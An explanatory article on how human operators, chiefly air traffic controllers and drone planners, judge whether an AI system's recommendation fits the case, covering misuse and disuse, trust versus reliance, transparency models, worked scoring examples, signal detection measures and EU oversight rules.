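# How understanding an AI system's advice lets an operator judge whether it fits the problem

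## What does an operator decide when an AI system gives advice?

An AI advisory is a computer system's recommendation, which a person may accept, change or reject. That person, the operator, is responsible for the decision. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, has dealt with such advice for decades. Much of the research concerns air traffic control, where a proposal may be useful for only a minute or two and a bad one can bring two aircraft too close together. As early as 1991, work by the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, dealt with an aid that calculated a single resolution for each predicted conflict and displayed it to the controller. How well operators decide depends on what they know about the situation and the reasons for the advice.

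For example, suppose an air traffic controller is watching a sector of high-altitude airspace. Two aircraft at the same level are on converging tracks, and the software predicts a loss of separation, meaning they will pass closer together than the rules permit. A line on the radar display shows a proposed turn of 15 degrees to the right for the first aircraft. The controller can send the instruction unchanged, alter it, or reject it and find another solution.

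Researchers study such advice in simulators that resemble this scene. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, gave controllers a heading advisory for a pair of aircraft in conflict. The controllers responded by clicking EXECUTE, with or without changing the advice, or (in the Swedish half of the study) REJECT. Controllers can have very little time to decide. In an earlier simulator, described in Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, both aircraft turned amber 60 seconds before a loss of separation, then red, with an audible alarm, once fewer than 30 seconds remained. In a 2012 NASA simulation, described in Mercer, Gomez and colleagues' *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, one tool put suggested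 headings into the aircraft's data block, the label beside its radar symbol, when the predicted loss of separation was less than three minutes away. Those headings were for information only, so the controller still had to act and was free to do something else.

### Four possible outcomes

Whether the proposed turn was right for this traffic, and whether the controller accepted it, together give four outcomes.

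| | The advice is right for the case | The advice is wrong for the case |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator accepts** | Hit: the controller orders a turn that resolves the conflict safely | Misuse: the controller orders a turn that leads into a new conflict |
| **The operator rejects** | Disuse: the controller turns down a good solution | Correct rejection: the controller turns down a bad one and looks for another |

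"Hit" and "correct rejection" come from signal detection theory, a set of methods psychologists use to measure how well a person tells a signal from noise. "Misuse" and "disuse" come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 sorted people's dealings with automation into four categories. Use meant that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse meant relying on it too much, so that people fail to monitor it or make biased decisions. Disuse meant neglecting or underusing it. Abuse meant that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which could promote misuse and disuse among operators.

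Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, suppose that 10 of every 1,000 pairs of aircraft are in conflict, and that an alarm detects all 10 but also goes off for 5 percent of the harmless pairs. About 50 of its roughly 60 alarms will be false. A controller who learns to ignore the alarm has good reason to, but will also miss the 10 real warnings.

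*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, soon brought the two words into the study of advice by applying them to automated aids. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the research on trust, illustrated the two kinds of failure with real cases. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

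In cases like these, "misuse" and "disuse" describe how a person uses a whole machine over hours or months. Applied to advice, misuse means accepting a single wrong recommendation, and disuse means rejecting a single right one. Neither word implies blame in this sense. If a controller accepts a bad turn, that is misuse even when nobody could have recognised the turn as bad from the information on the display.

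The table simplifies in other ways too. Lee and See point out that reliance is often a matter of degree. A controller who turns the aircraft right as advised, but by 20 degrees instead of 15, has only partly accepted the advice. It is even harder to say which advice is "right", because an appropriate recommendation is one that suits the goals, constraints and facts of the present case, and several different turns may do that. Westin and colleagues told the controllers in their earlier simulator study that an advisory would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for alternatives they preferred. It would be odd to call it disuse when a controller rejected such advice for a better turn.

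The result also doesn't show whether the advice was right. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues used a NASA planner that recommends airports for emergency diversions. For three of the six aircraft in each scenario, the planner estimated that even the safest airport within reach offered only a 40 to 65 percent chance of a successful landing. If that estimate was sound, the recommendation was appropriate even when the first attempt to land failed.

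### Trust, reliance and awareness of the situation

Reliability is the share of a system's recommendations that are correct. If 190 of the last 200 turns that the controller's tool proposed were correct, its reliability over that period is 95 percent. Reliability is a property of the tool, and the controller may know it, guess at it or be mistaken about it.

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The controller trusts the tool to the extent that they expect its turn to keep the two aircraft apart. Reliance is a behaviour, in this case clicking EXECUTE. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance with a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. A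 controller can believe that the tool has good data, trust it and intend to use it, but not have time to open the menu. A controller who has little trust in the tool may still click EXECUTE because they have ten other aircraft to watch. Counting clicks therefore measures reliance, and an observer should be cautious about inferring trust from it.

What the controller knows about the traffic goes by the name of situation awareness. The standard definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes, is one that the human factors researcher Mica Endsley gave in 1988. It has three levels:

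- Level 1 is perception of what is present. The controller sees the two aircraft, their headings and speeds, and a third aircraft some distance off to the right.
- Level 2 is comprehension of what it means. The controller understands that the first two are converging, and that the proposed turn points towards the third.
- Level 3 is projection of what will happen next. The controller foresees that, two minutes after the turn, the first aircraft will be too close to the third.

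A controller who stops at the first level may accept the turn despite having seen everything needed to reject it. The National Academies committee also includes in awareness the AI system's current and projected performance, its status, and the information it has. A controller who knows that the tool receives no data about thunderstorms has reason to double-check any right turn it proposes when there is a storm on the right.

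Transparency means showing the operator, at the time of the decision, what the system is doing, why, and what result to expect. Westin, Borst and colleagues built three versions of their display with different levels of transparency. The simplest showed the controller only a line for the advised heading. The second added a diagram around the aircraft, with red zones for the headings and speeds that would lead to conflict, so the controller could see whether the advised heading was clear of them. The third also explained the chosen solution in text, including the planned distance between the aircraft as they pass each other.

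Some authors use explainability and transparency interchangeably. The National Academies committee treats explainability as one of two components of transparency. Explainability provides the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation after the fact, while display transparency provides a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. The committee believes that people under time pressure must depend mainly on the display, and that explanations mostly help them understand the system better for the next occasion. For example, a controller with 60 seconds left can use a red zone on the display, but three paragraphs of reasons are more useful after the shift.

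### Usually right, or right here

The controller can ask whether the system is usually right, and also whether the proposed turn is right in this situation. The controller can answer the first question from the system's record, but that record is at best indirect evidence on the second.

Suppose the tool has been right in 98 cases out of 100. The authorities closed a block of airspace to the right of the first aircraft ten minutes ago for military flying, and the tool has no data about the closure. Its 15-degree turn would separate the two aircraft but send one of them into the closed block. An older tool on the same desk, right in only 60 cases out of 100, proposes a turn to the left, where the sky is empty. In this case, the less reliable tool gives the better advice. A controller who compared only the two records would choose the wrong turn, a mistake that looking at the map would prevent.

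Something similar happened in a simulation at the US Federal Aviation Administration, where the advice concerned altitude rather than heading. Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, tested a tool that ranked possible solutions to a conflict and highlighted the best. In that airspace, westbound aircraft crossing the sector fly at even altitudes and eastbound aircraft at odd ones, unless the controller has approval for an exception. The tool did not take this rule into account, so its top-ranked altitude could resolve the conflict and still be wrong for the aircraft's direction of flight. Hah and colleagues timed one such case. The controller opened the menu, saw the advised altitude, and turned to the list of other altitudes at 13.5 seconds. They picked 40,000 feet at 20.9 seconds and sent it to the aircraft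 at 32.1 seconds. The researchers estimated that a correct suggestion would have saved about 20 seconds.

The controller could reject that advice because they knew a rule that the tool ignored. Designers can fix this kind of omission once they find it, and Hah and colleagues suggested that the tool might need to drop such altitudes before controllers could use it in real operations. Until someone finds the omission, only a person who knows the case can catch the bad advice. Advice can also fall short when no rule is missing. In *Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution*, Surakitbanharn, Dao and colleagues observe that a mathematically optimal solution may not be the best one overall when human factors also count.

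To find out whether a recommendation is right here, the operator has to verify it, that is, check it against the facts of the case before acting on it. In the study by Sadler and colleagues, verification meant that the pilot opened the airport weather broadcast or the approach charts on which the planner had based its recommendation. Such checks take time, and they do not always improve the result. Let r be the system's reliability, h the share of right advice that the operator accepts and q the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. The share of correct decisions is then

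rh + (1 − r)q.

An operator who accepts everything has h = 1 and q = 0, and is correct as often as the system, in a share r of cases. Judging each case does better only if the operator rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones, that is, if (1 − r)q > r(1 − h). Suppose a system with 95 percent reliability makes 100 recommendations, 95 of them right. An operator who rejects four of the five wrong ones and two of the right ones makes 97 correct decisions. An operator who rejects the same four wrong ones but ten right ones makes 89, fewer than the 95 they would get by accepting everything.

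This count gives all errors equal weight, though they are seldom equally serious. A controller who rejects a good turn usually spends some extra seconds and perhaps gives the aircraft a longer route, since another solution will often work. Accepting a bad turn may lead to a loss of separation between two aircraft, so avoiding one such misuse can justify a few needless rejections.

The operator's responsibility is another reason to judge the case itself. Hah and colleagues write that controllers have software to help detect conflicts but remain responsible for detecting and resolving them. Controllers answer for each pair of aircraft. The tool's 98 percent record describes its performance over many cases, so it is a poor defence for an order that sent this aircraft into airspace the controller's own map showed as closed. Hah and colleagues also warned that controllers who distrust the tool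 may not use it, and that those who trust it fully may not realise when it has given them incorrect information.

The controller need not carry all of the blame. IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), guidance from the international federation of controllers' associations, reasons that because people both build and use technology, every failure is a human failure and responsibility has to be divided between humans. On this view, designers who left the altitude rule out of a tool share responsibility for what follows. The controller is still the last person who can stop the instruction, but it is fair to hold them responsible for stopping it only if they had the time and information to judge the advice. With a bare line on the display and 30 seconds left, they may have neither, and can then judge the advice only by the tool's record.

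## What does an operator need to understand to judge a recommendation?

To judge advice by more than the system's record, an operator has to know something about the situation and how the system arrived at its proposal. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out what an interface should show for this purpose in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory on robots and planning software. They called these systems agents because such systems pursue goals with some independence. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model has three levels, which correspond to perception, comprehension and projection in Endsley's definition of situation awareness.

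Endsley's levels describe what a person knows about the whole environment, whereas the SAT levels describe what the interface shows about the agent. An operator can therefore understand an agent thoroughly and still not know of a storm on the route it chose.

### The three levels of the SAT model

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. In one prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles, a possible path appears as a dashed line on a map and turns solid once the operator confirms the plan. The operator can use this information to check whether the agent is working on the right problem. If the order was to go to the south bridge but the dashed line leads to the north bridge, the operator can reject the plan without knowing anything about the algorithm.

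Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning, including the constraints on the plan and the affordances, which are features of the situation that make an action possible or easier. Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell in which the vehicles that can reach the target soonest have the largest icons, and an icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. An operator who wonders why the agent didn't choose the closest vehicle can quickly see that it lacks the right equipment.

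At this level the operator can check whether the agent's grounds are true and relevant, and whether any are missing. Missing grounds are the hardest to notice because nothing on the screen marks them unless designers add a cue. For example, in the interface for a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers, a blue icon with a cell tower meant that the robot needed more information about signal strength along a possible route. But an icon like this can only flag gaps that the designers foresaw.

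Level 3 covers the outcome the agent predicts, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the prediction. A timeline can show when each vehicle will finish its task, and wide margins around a projected path can show that the vehicle may stray from it. The operator can then judge whether the predicted result is good enough for the mission and how badly it might turn out.

A single figure such as "80 percent likely to succeed" doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. The National Academies committee reports a scheme by Endsley and Jones that separates four sources: the data may be old or contradictory, the software may misclassify what the data show, the situation may develop differently from the forecast, and the chosen action may fail to produce the desired result. The distinction matters because a newer weather report can reduce the uncertainty that comes from old data, but it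 can't remove the chance that an engine fails. *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) also separates uncertainty that more data would reduce from randomness in the phenomenon itself.

Uncertainty is also hard to display well. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, although the odds increase about fivefold, from 19:1 to 99:1. They suggest using ranges and graphics instead of bare probabilities, but concede that the research on the best format is far from clear. In one air traffic control study they cite, showing uncertainty with colours and symbols improved people's judgements, but adding the projected path did not significantly increase accuracy.

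Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate kinds of information, not all of which an operator always needs. They suggest that in an urgent situation, the proposed action and the projected outcome may be enough. Leaving out the rest saves time, but it removes the information that would reveal a faulty premise. For example, an operator who sees only a predicted arrival time can't tell whether it accounts for a storm.

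### What the 2018 revision added

In the original model, information flows from the agent to the operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) added a flow in the other direction. In its example, an agent bases its plan on constraints x, y and z. The operator has read intelligence reports that the agent cannot access, knows that z is unimportant, and tells the agent to plan again with only x and y. If the agent did not display its reasoning, the operator might never realise that z had made the plan worse.

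Besides accepting, changing or rejecting advice, the operator can correct one of its premises and ask for a new recommendation. The revised model describes how such a correction should spread through the agent's planning. A change of plan alters which constraints matter, and new constraints alter the predicted outcome. Outcomes also affect plans. For example, if a vehicle is predicted to reach a road sign but gets stuck in mud, its actual state no longer matches the prediction, so it has to replan, with getting out of the mud as its new goal.

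The revision also covers teamwork, so the interface should show which tasks belong to the operator, the agent or both. The agent also needs information about the operator's intentions and constraints. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues argue that a good interface should let the operator adjust each component to correct the agent or supply facts it lacks.

Much of this was still a proposal in 2018. The team planned to give the squad robot's display controls for changing the priority of constraints and to test them in a future study. They also considered adding a chat box to their vehicle planner, but thought the chat box would require either extensive operator training or software that could reliably interpret natural language. The revision therefore describes what two-way transparency should make possible, while the experiments the team reviewed mostly tested information flowing from the agent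 to the person.

### Understanding the task, the system and the teamwork

In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, divides what a person needs to know when working with AI into three kinds of situation awareness: taskwork, agent and teamwork.

Taskwork awareness means knowing about the job and its surroundings. An operator who sends out vehicles, for example, needs to know the deadline, the terrain and the weather. Agent awareness means knowing about the AI system. In *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) lists what a person should be able to find out about a system: what it knows and doesn't know about the situation, what it is doing and why, what it will do soon, and whether it can handle present and upcoming conditions or the person needs to intervene.

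Teamwork awareness means knowing how the person and the system divide the work. If the operator believes the planning software checks the weather, but the software's designers assumed the operator would do it, a vehicle may fly into a storm even when the operator and the software each do their own part well. The National Academies committee adds that when responsibilities shift between people and AI during a mission, people have to keep track of who is doing what.

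Like the National Academies committee, Endsley distinguishes real-time transparency from after-the-fact explainability. In her 2019 presentation, transparency also covers more than reasons and is part of the interface the operator already uses, while explanations are separate from the system's outputs. Explanations mostly build a mental model, a person's general understanding of how the system works. It lasts longer than awareness of one situation, but it can go out of date. Endsley notes that developers may update a learning system every day, week or month, so training operators once is not enough.

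The committee cites Miller's argument that operators in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to review an AI system's performance as it happens, and should instead learn what they need beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in a debriefing. The committee left to further research whether operators should get more information in real time. The answer probably depends on how much time the task allows. Someone planning tomorrow's convoy can read a page of reasons before deciding, and the committee accepts that explanations can directly help with decisions when there is time to absorb them.

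Other authors distinguish transparency from explainability by content instead of timing. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues define transparency as insight into a system's inputs, algorithms and decision process, and explainability as ensuring that users can understand the reasons for its actions. Under either definition, an operator needs to know the reasons for a recommendation before acting on it to judge whether it is sound.

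### Checking one recommendation step by step

An example with invented numbers shows how the pieces fit together. It resembles the vehicle-planning task that researchers later used to test the SAT levels. An operator has to send a drone with medical supplies to a field station. Two drones are available at different bases, and planning software recommends one of them. The software gives each drone a score of

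100 − 2t − b,

where t is the flight time in minutes and b is the percentage of the battery that the flight will use. The drone with the higher score wins.

Drone A is 12 kilometres from the station. At one kilometre a minute it will arrive in 12 minutes and use 20 percent of its battery, so its score is 100 − 24 − 20 = 56. Drone B is 18 kilometres away, needs 18 minutes and uses 16 percent of its larger battery, so its score is 100 − 36 − 16 = 48. The software recommends drone A because it scores 8 points higher.

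The display shows the proposed route, the two flight times, the battery use and the scores. On a second screen, a map from the weather service shows a storm across drone A's route. The operator can check the recommendation as follows:

1. Check the goal. The software has the right station and the right supplies, so it is solving the right problem.
2. Compare the reasons with the facts. The display lists flight time and battery use but does not mention the weather.
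3. Find out whether the storm is missing from the calculation or only from the display. The proposed route runs straight through the storm, and 12 kilometres at one kilometre a minute takes exactly 12 minutes. The software has made no allowance for a detour.
4. Estimate what the storm would change. These drones have to fly around storms, and the operator estimates that the detour will add 5 minutes and 6 percent of the battery.
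5. Recompute the score. Drone A now needs 17 minutes and 26 percent of its battery, so its score is 100 − 34 − 26 = 40.
6. Check the alternative. Drone B's route is clear, so its score remains 48.

Drone B now leads by 8 points, so the operator has good reason to reject the recommendation. To judge it, they needed the scoring rule, the weather map and some experience of how long a detour takes, but they did not need to know how reliable the software usually is or understand its code.

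Now suppose the storm is smaller, and the detour adds only 2 minutes and 2 percent of the battery. Drone A's score falls to 100 − 28 − 22 = 50, which is still higher than drone B's. The software still wrongly leaves out the storm, but its recommendation is right. An operator who rejected the advice as soon as they spotted the omission would turn down the better drone, which is a case of disuse.

| | Drone A | Drone B | Better choice |
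|---|---|---|---|
| Software's calculation, without the storm | 56 | 48 | A |
| Large storm: 5 more minutes, 6 percent more battery | 40 | 48 | B |
| Small storm: 2 more minutes, 2 percent more battery | 50 | 48 | A |

The operator does not have to calculate the new scores exactly. An omission that affects only drone A changes the choice if it costs more than A's lead of 8 points. If the detour adds Δt minutes and Δb percent of the battery, that happens when

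2Δt + Δb > 8.

The large storm subtracts 16 points and the small one 6. If A had led by 30 points, the operator could have ignored both storms. A display that shows the margin between the options is therefore more useful for this check than one that shows only the winner.

Sometimes the operator cannot tell how large the detour will be. Let p be the probability that it takes 16 points off the score, and suppose that otherwise it takes off 6. The expected loss is 16p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 10p, which exceeds 8 when p is greater than 0.2. If the operator puts the chance of the long detour at 30 percent, drone B has the better expected score. This calculation assumes the operator cares about the average score. If a late drone would be useless, the operator should compare the drones' chances of arriving on time instead.

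### What the check depends on

#### Independent access to the facts

The operator found the omission because the weather map and the software used different data sources. If both had used the same incomplete feed, the map would have shown clear sky, the software's reasons would not have mentioned weather, and the operator would have seen no discrepancy. A check against the system's own data can find errors in the reasoning but not in the data.

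Separate sources can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of a very old weather report, which may no longer be accurate and may make some of a plan's options obsolete. They suggest a colour-coded list showing how reliable each factor in the plan is, so the operator knows which facts to check again.

Available facts help only if the operator looks for them. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that people tend to anchor on an AI system's recommendation, starting from it and then gathering information to agree or disagree with it. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a flight-planning study by Smith, McCoy and Layton in which the support system made a poor recommendation. Of the participants who saw it before exploring on their own, 36 percent chose it. An operator who studies the weather map before opening the recommendation may be less likely to anchor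 on it.

People are also poor judges of their own situation awareness. Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how people rated their awareness and how aware they actually were. An operator who has missed the storm may feel as well informed as one who has seen it, and so see no reason to look again.

#### Knowledge of a good solution

The operator in the example knew that drones have to fly around storms and roughly how long that takes. A newcomer might see the storm and conclude only that something is wrong. Chen and colleagues' table of outcomes includes a case that a simple division into accepting and rejecting leaves out. In this case, the operator is right to reject the advice but chooses a solution that is also wrong. For example, the operator might send a third drone that can't carry the supplies, and the mission would still fail.

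Operators also need to know what the goal requires, because the software's score may not measure it well. With the large storm, drone A scores 40 and drone B 48, but A still arrives after 17 minutes and B after 18. If the supplies are for routine restocking, the battery savings may well justify the extra minute. If someone at the station is bleeding, the operator should probably send A, provided it can make the detour safely. Recomputing the software's score would lead to the wrong choice in that emergency, even though every number in it was correct.

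Operators can lose this knowledge. Endsley repeats a warning from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that people who oversee automation need more skill but get less practice. An operator who has accepted the planner's routes for two years may no longer be able to estimate a detour.

#### A faithful display

A display is faithful if the reasons it shows are the ones that produced the recommendation. Suppose the software had accounted for the storm, and the 12 minutes already included a route around it, but the display didn't list the weather. The operator would then penalize the recommendation for the storm a second time and might reject good advice. It would be more dangerous for the display to list "weather checked" when the calculation had ignored the weather, because the operator might then not look at the map at all.

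With a scoring rule like the one above, designers can show the terms of the formula. Systems that learn from data have no such list of rules, and Endsley observes that even their developers often do not know which features of a situation the systems use. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues note that explanations of such systems may not reflect how the system reached its decision, a problem that also affects the written explanations of language models.

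One attempt to show the reasoning of a learned system comes from air traffic control. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a neural network to steer a simulated aircraft across a square of 40 by 40 nautical miles, around a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step the network could turn the aircraft 5 degrees left, turn it 5 degrees right or keep the heading. It estimated a value for each action, written Q, and chose the action with the highest value. To explain the choices, the researchers calculated

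∂Q_max / ∂s,

which measures how much the highest value would change if one of the inputs s changed slightly. They displayed the results as bars for the aircraft's position, its heading, its distance to the target and the position of the no-fly zone. The bars for the no-fly zone were highest as the aircraft passed close to it, and the bar for the target dominated on the final approach.

The bars come from the network itself, which is an advantage over an explanation that someone writes afterwards, but they would give a controller only part of what the drone operator had. A tall bar for the no-fly zone shows that the zone's position strongly affects the value of the best action, but not why a left turn is better than a right turn. For that, the controller would need to see how the inputs affect the difference between the two turns' values, which corresponds to the margin between the drones.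 Weather has no bar because it was not an input, and a controller would have to know this to notice that it was missing. Mehmeti and colleagues examined the bars but did not report testing whether controllers could use them to catch a bad turn.

#### Enough time

The six steps might take a practised operator a minute or two. An operator who has 20 seconds may only have time to notice the storm, and must then accept or reject the advice without knowing whether its flaw matters. More explanation can make this worse. The National Academies committee describes explanations, which some researchers call soliloquies, that reproduce a system's entire chain of reasoning and often contain more than the person wants to know.

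Compressing the information can also make it harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues discuss an icon that combined five levels of evidence about risk and trust in one symbol. They warn that operators would need a long time to learn its many variants, and that two variants could look almost the same while meaning different things.

Designers can let operators do part of this work in advance, when they are less busy. An operator who has already worked out that a typical storm lowers a route's score by 6 to 16 points can accept a recommendation with a 30-point lead at once and save their time for the close cases. The software could also do the recalculation. In the two-way exchange that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues propose, the operator would mark the storm on the map and the planner would return new scores. The operator would still have to notice the storm and check that the new route avoids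 it.

### What European rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include some that employers use in recruitment and some that help run critical infrastructure. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide to disregard, override or reverse that output in a particular situation, and to stop the system.

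Article 14 therefore requires that people be able to understand the system and override it. It also requires providers, particularly those whose systems give recommendations, to help these people remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the law moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

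According to Mehmeti and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) guidance on AI distinguishes explanations by who needs them. Developers need one kind, end users need another during operations, and organisations need a third afterwards for governance and maintenance. An air traffic controller deciding whether to accept a proposed turn is an end user. EASA treats explainability as one element of a system's trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, so a controller can receive a good explanation from a trustworthy tool and still reject its advice.

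EASA's classification of AI systems, which Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues reproduce, is based partly on whether people can override the system. Level 1 systems assist people, including by helping them make decisions and select actions, and the drone planner would probably belong there. Level 2 covers teaming between people and AI. Level 3 systems make decisions and act on them, and people can override them at level 3A but not at level 3B. Level 3B might apply, for example, to a system that keeps an aircraft safe after human oversight has been lost.

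An operator could have all the powers in Article 14 and still be unable to carry out the check on the drones. The article sets no minimum time for judging a recommendation and does not require a source of facts separate from the system's own data. The organisation that deploys the system largely determines whether the operator has a weather map and a minute to look at it.

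## How does judging a recommendation differ from trusting the system?

An operator with no weather map and no time to spare has to rely on trust. Lee and See think trust matters most in these situations, because it guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely or when the situation demands a response that no procedure covers. But trust is an attitude towards the system, and the operator has to decide about one recommendation, so they can trust the system the right amount and still accept the wrong route.

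### How well trust matches the system

Lee and See describe how well trust matches a system's capabilities in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. If a drone planner is right in 80 of every 100 cases, an operator with calibrated trust expects it to be right in about 80. An operator who expects 99 overtrusts the planner, which can lead to misuse, and one who expects 40 distrusts it, which can lead to disuse.

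Resolution is how much an operator's trust changes when the system's capability changes. If an update raises the planner's reliability from 60 to 95 percent and the operator's trust barely changes, the resolution is poor.

Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, an operator might trust the planner's flight times but not its battery estimates. With high temporal specificity, the operator's trust rises and falls with the planner's capability from moment to moment, dropping, for instance, when a storm arrives that the planner can't take into account.

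Lee and See expect trust with good calibration, high resolution and high specificity to reduce misuse and disuse. But neither calibration alone nor the system's record helps an operator much with a single decision.

### What a trust score leaves out

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate a system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice in the right cases. Twenty of them also collected ratings, such as trust, confidence or usefulness. It concludes that these ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. A person may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever assessing its advice.

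How someone rates their trust in a system also doesn't determine what they do with a particular recommendation. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and their intention to rely on the system followed its advice more often. But the scores accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it (r = 0.425). Scores tended to be lower among people who used the underlying evidence and higher among those who used the AI's explanations. The correlation doesn't show whether using the evidence made people doubt the system or whether people who already doubted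 it were more likely to use the evidence.

People who tend to trust automation do not necessarily judge it poorly. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the system's reliability stayed constant, highly complacent people detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while the others detected only 18.7 percent. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. Trust and accuracy can also depend on different properties of a system. In one experiment, the system's reliability changed how much people trusted it, while its transparency changed how accurately they decided.

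### Measuring judgement separately

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity, d′) and their general tendency to accept or reject it (response bias, c). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) used the theory to analyse how overseers detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) built on that work to study how people take advice.

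In the theory, an operator weighs the evidence for each recommendation and accepts it if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Right recommendations usually have more evidence in their favour than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups' average levels of evidence, measured in standard deviations, and response bias is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

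As before, h is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, or the hit rate. Let f be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong advice that they accept. If the evidence in both groups follows a normal distribution with the same spread, then

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½[z(h) + z(f)].

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For example, z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.4) is about −0.25. A d′ of 0 means the operator accepts wrong advice as often as right advice. The operator leans towards accepting advice if c is negative and towards rejecting it if c is positive.

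Suppose the planner makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Operator A trusts it and accepts 95 percent of both the right and the wrong ones. A accepts 76 right recommendations and rejects one wrong one, which makes 77 correct decisions. The two acceptance rates, h and f, are equal, so d′ is 0.

Operator B compares each route with the weather map and accepts 90 percent of the right recommendations and 40 percent of the wrong ones. B accepts 72 right recommendations and rejects 12 wrong ones, for 84 correct decisions. B's d′ is 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.5.

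Operator C knows that the planner is right 80 percent of the time, so C accepts 80 percent of its recommendations without looking at the cases. C's acceptance rate matches the planner's reliability, but C makes only 68 correct decisions out of 100, fewer than the 80 C would get by accepting everything.

| Operator | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
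| A | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 0 | −1.64 | 77 |
| B | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 1.53 | −0.51 | 84 |
| B, with more trust | 76 of 80 | about 11 of 20 | 1.53 | −0.88 | about 85 |
| C | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 0 | −0.84 | 68 |

B and C both accept 80 recommendations, so counting acceptances would not distinguish them, although B makes 16 more correct decisions.

In the third row, B trusts the planner more but is no better at reading the map. Sensitivity stays the same, but B now accepts 95 percent of the right advice. Then z(f) = 1.64 − 1.53 = 0.11, so B also accepts about 54 percent of the wrong advice. B makes slightly more correct decisions, because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, but now acts on about 11 bad recommendations instead of 8.

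Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does. B rejects four fewer good routes and accepts about 2.9 more bad ones. If accepting a bad route does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, B did better before. More trust also can't add many more correct decisions, since B can make at most about 85 at that sensitivity. If B instead got better at reading the map and d′ rose to 2, B could accept 95 percent of the right advice and only 36 percent of the wrong advice, making about 89 correct decisions.

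An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why researchers need to separate effects on judgment from effects on trust. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode 40.0 percent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers warn against reading the gain in appropriate reliance as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

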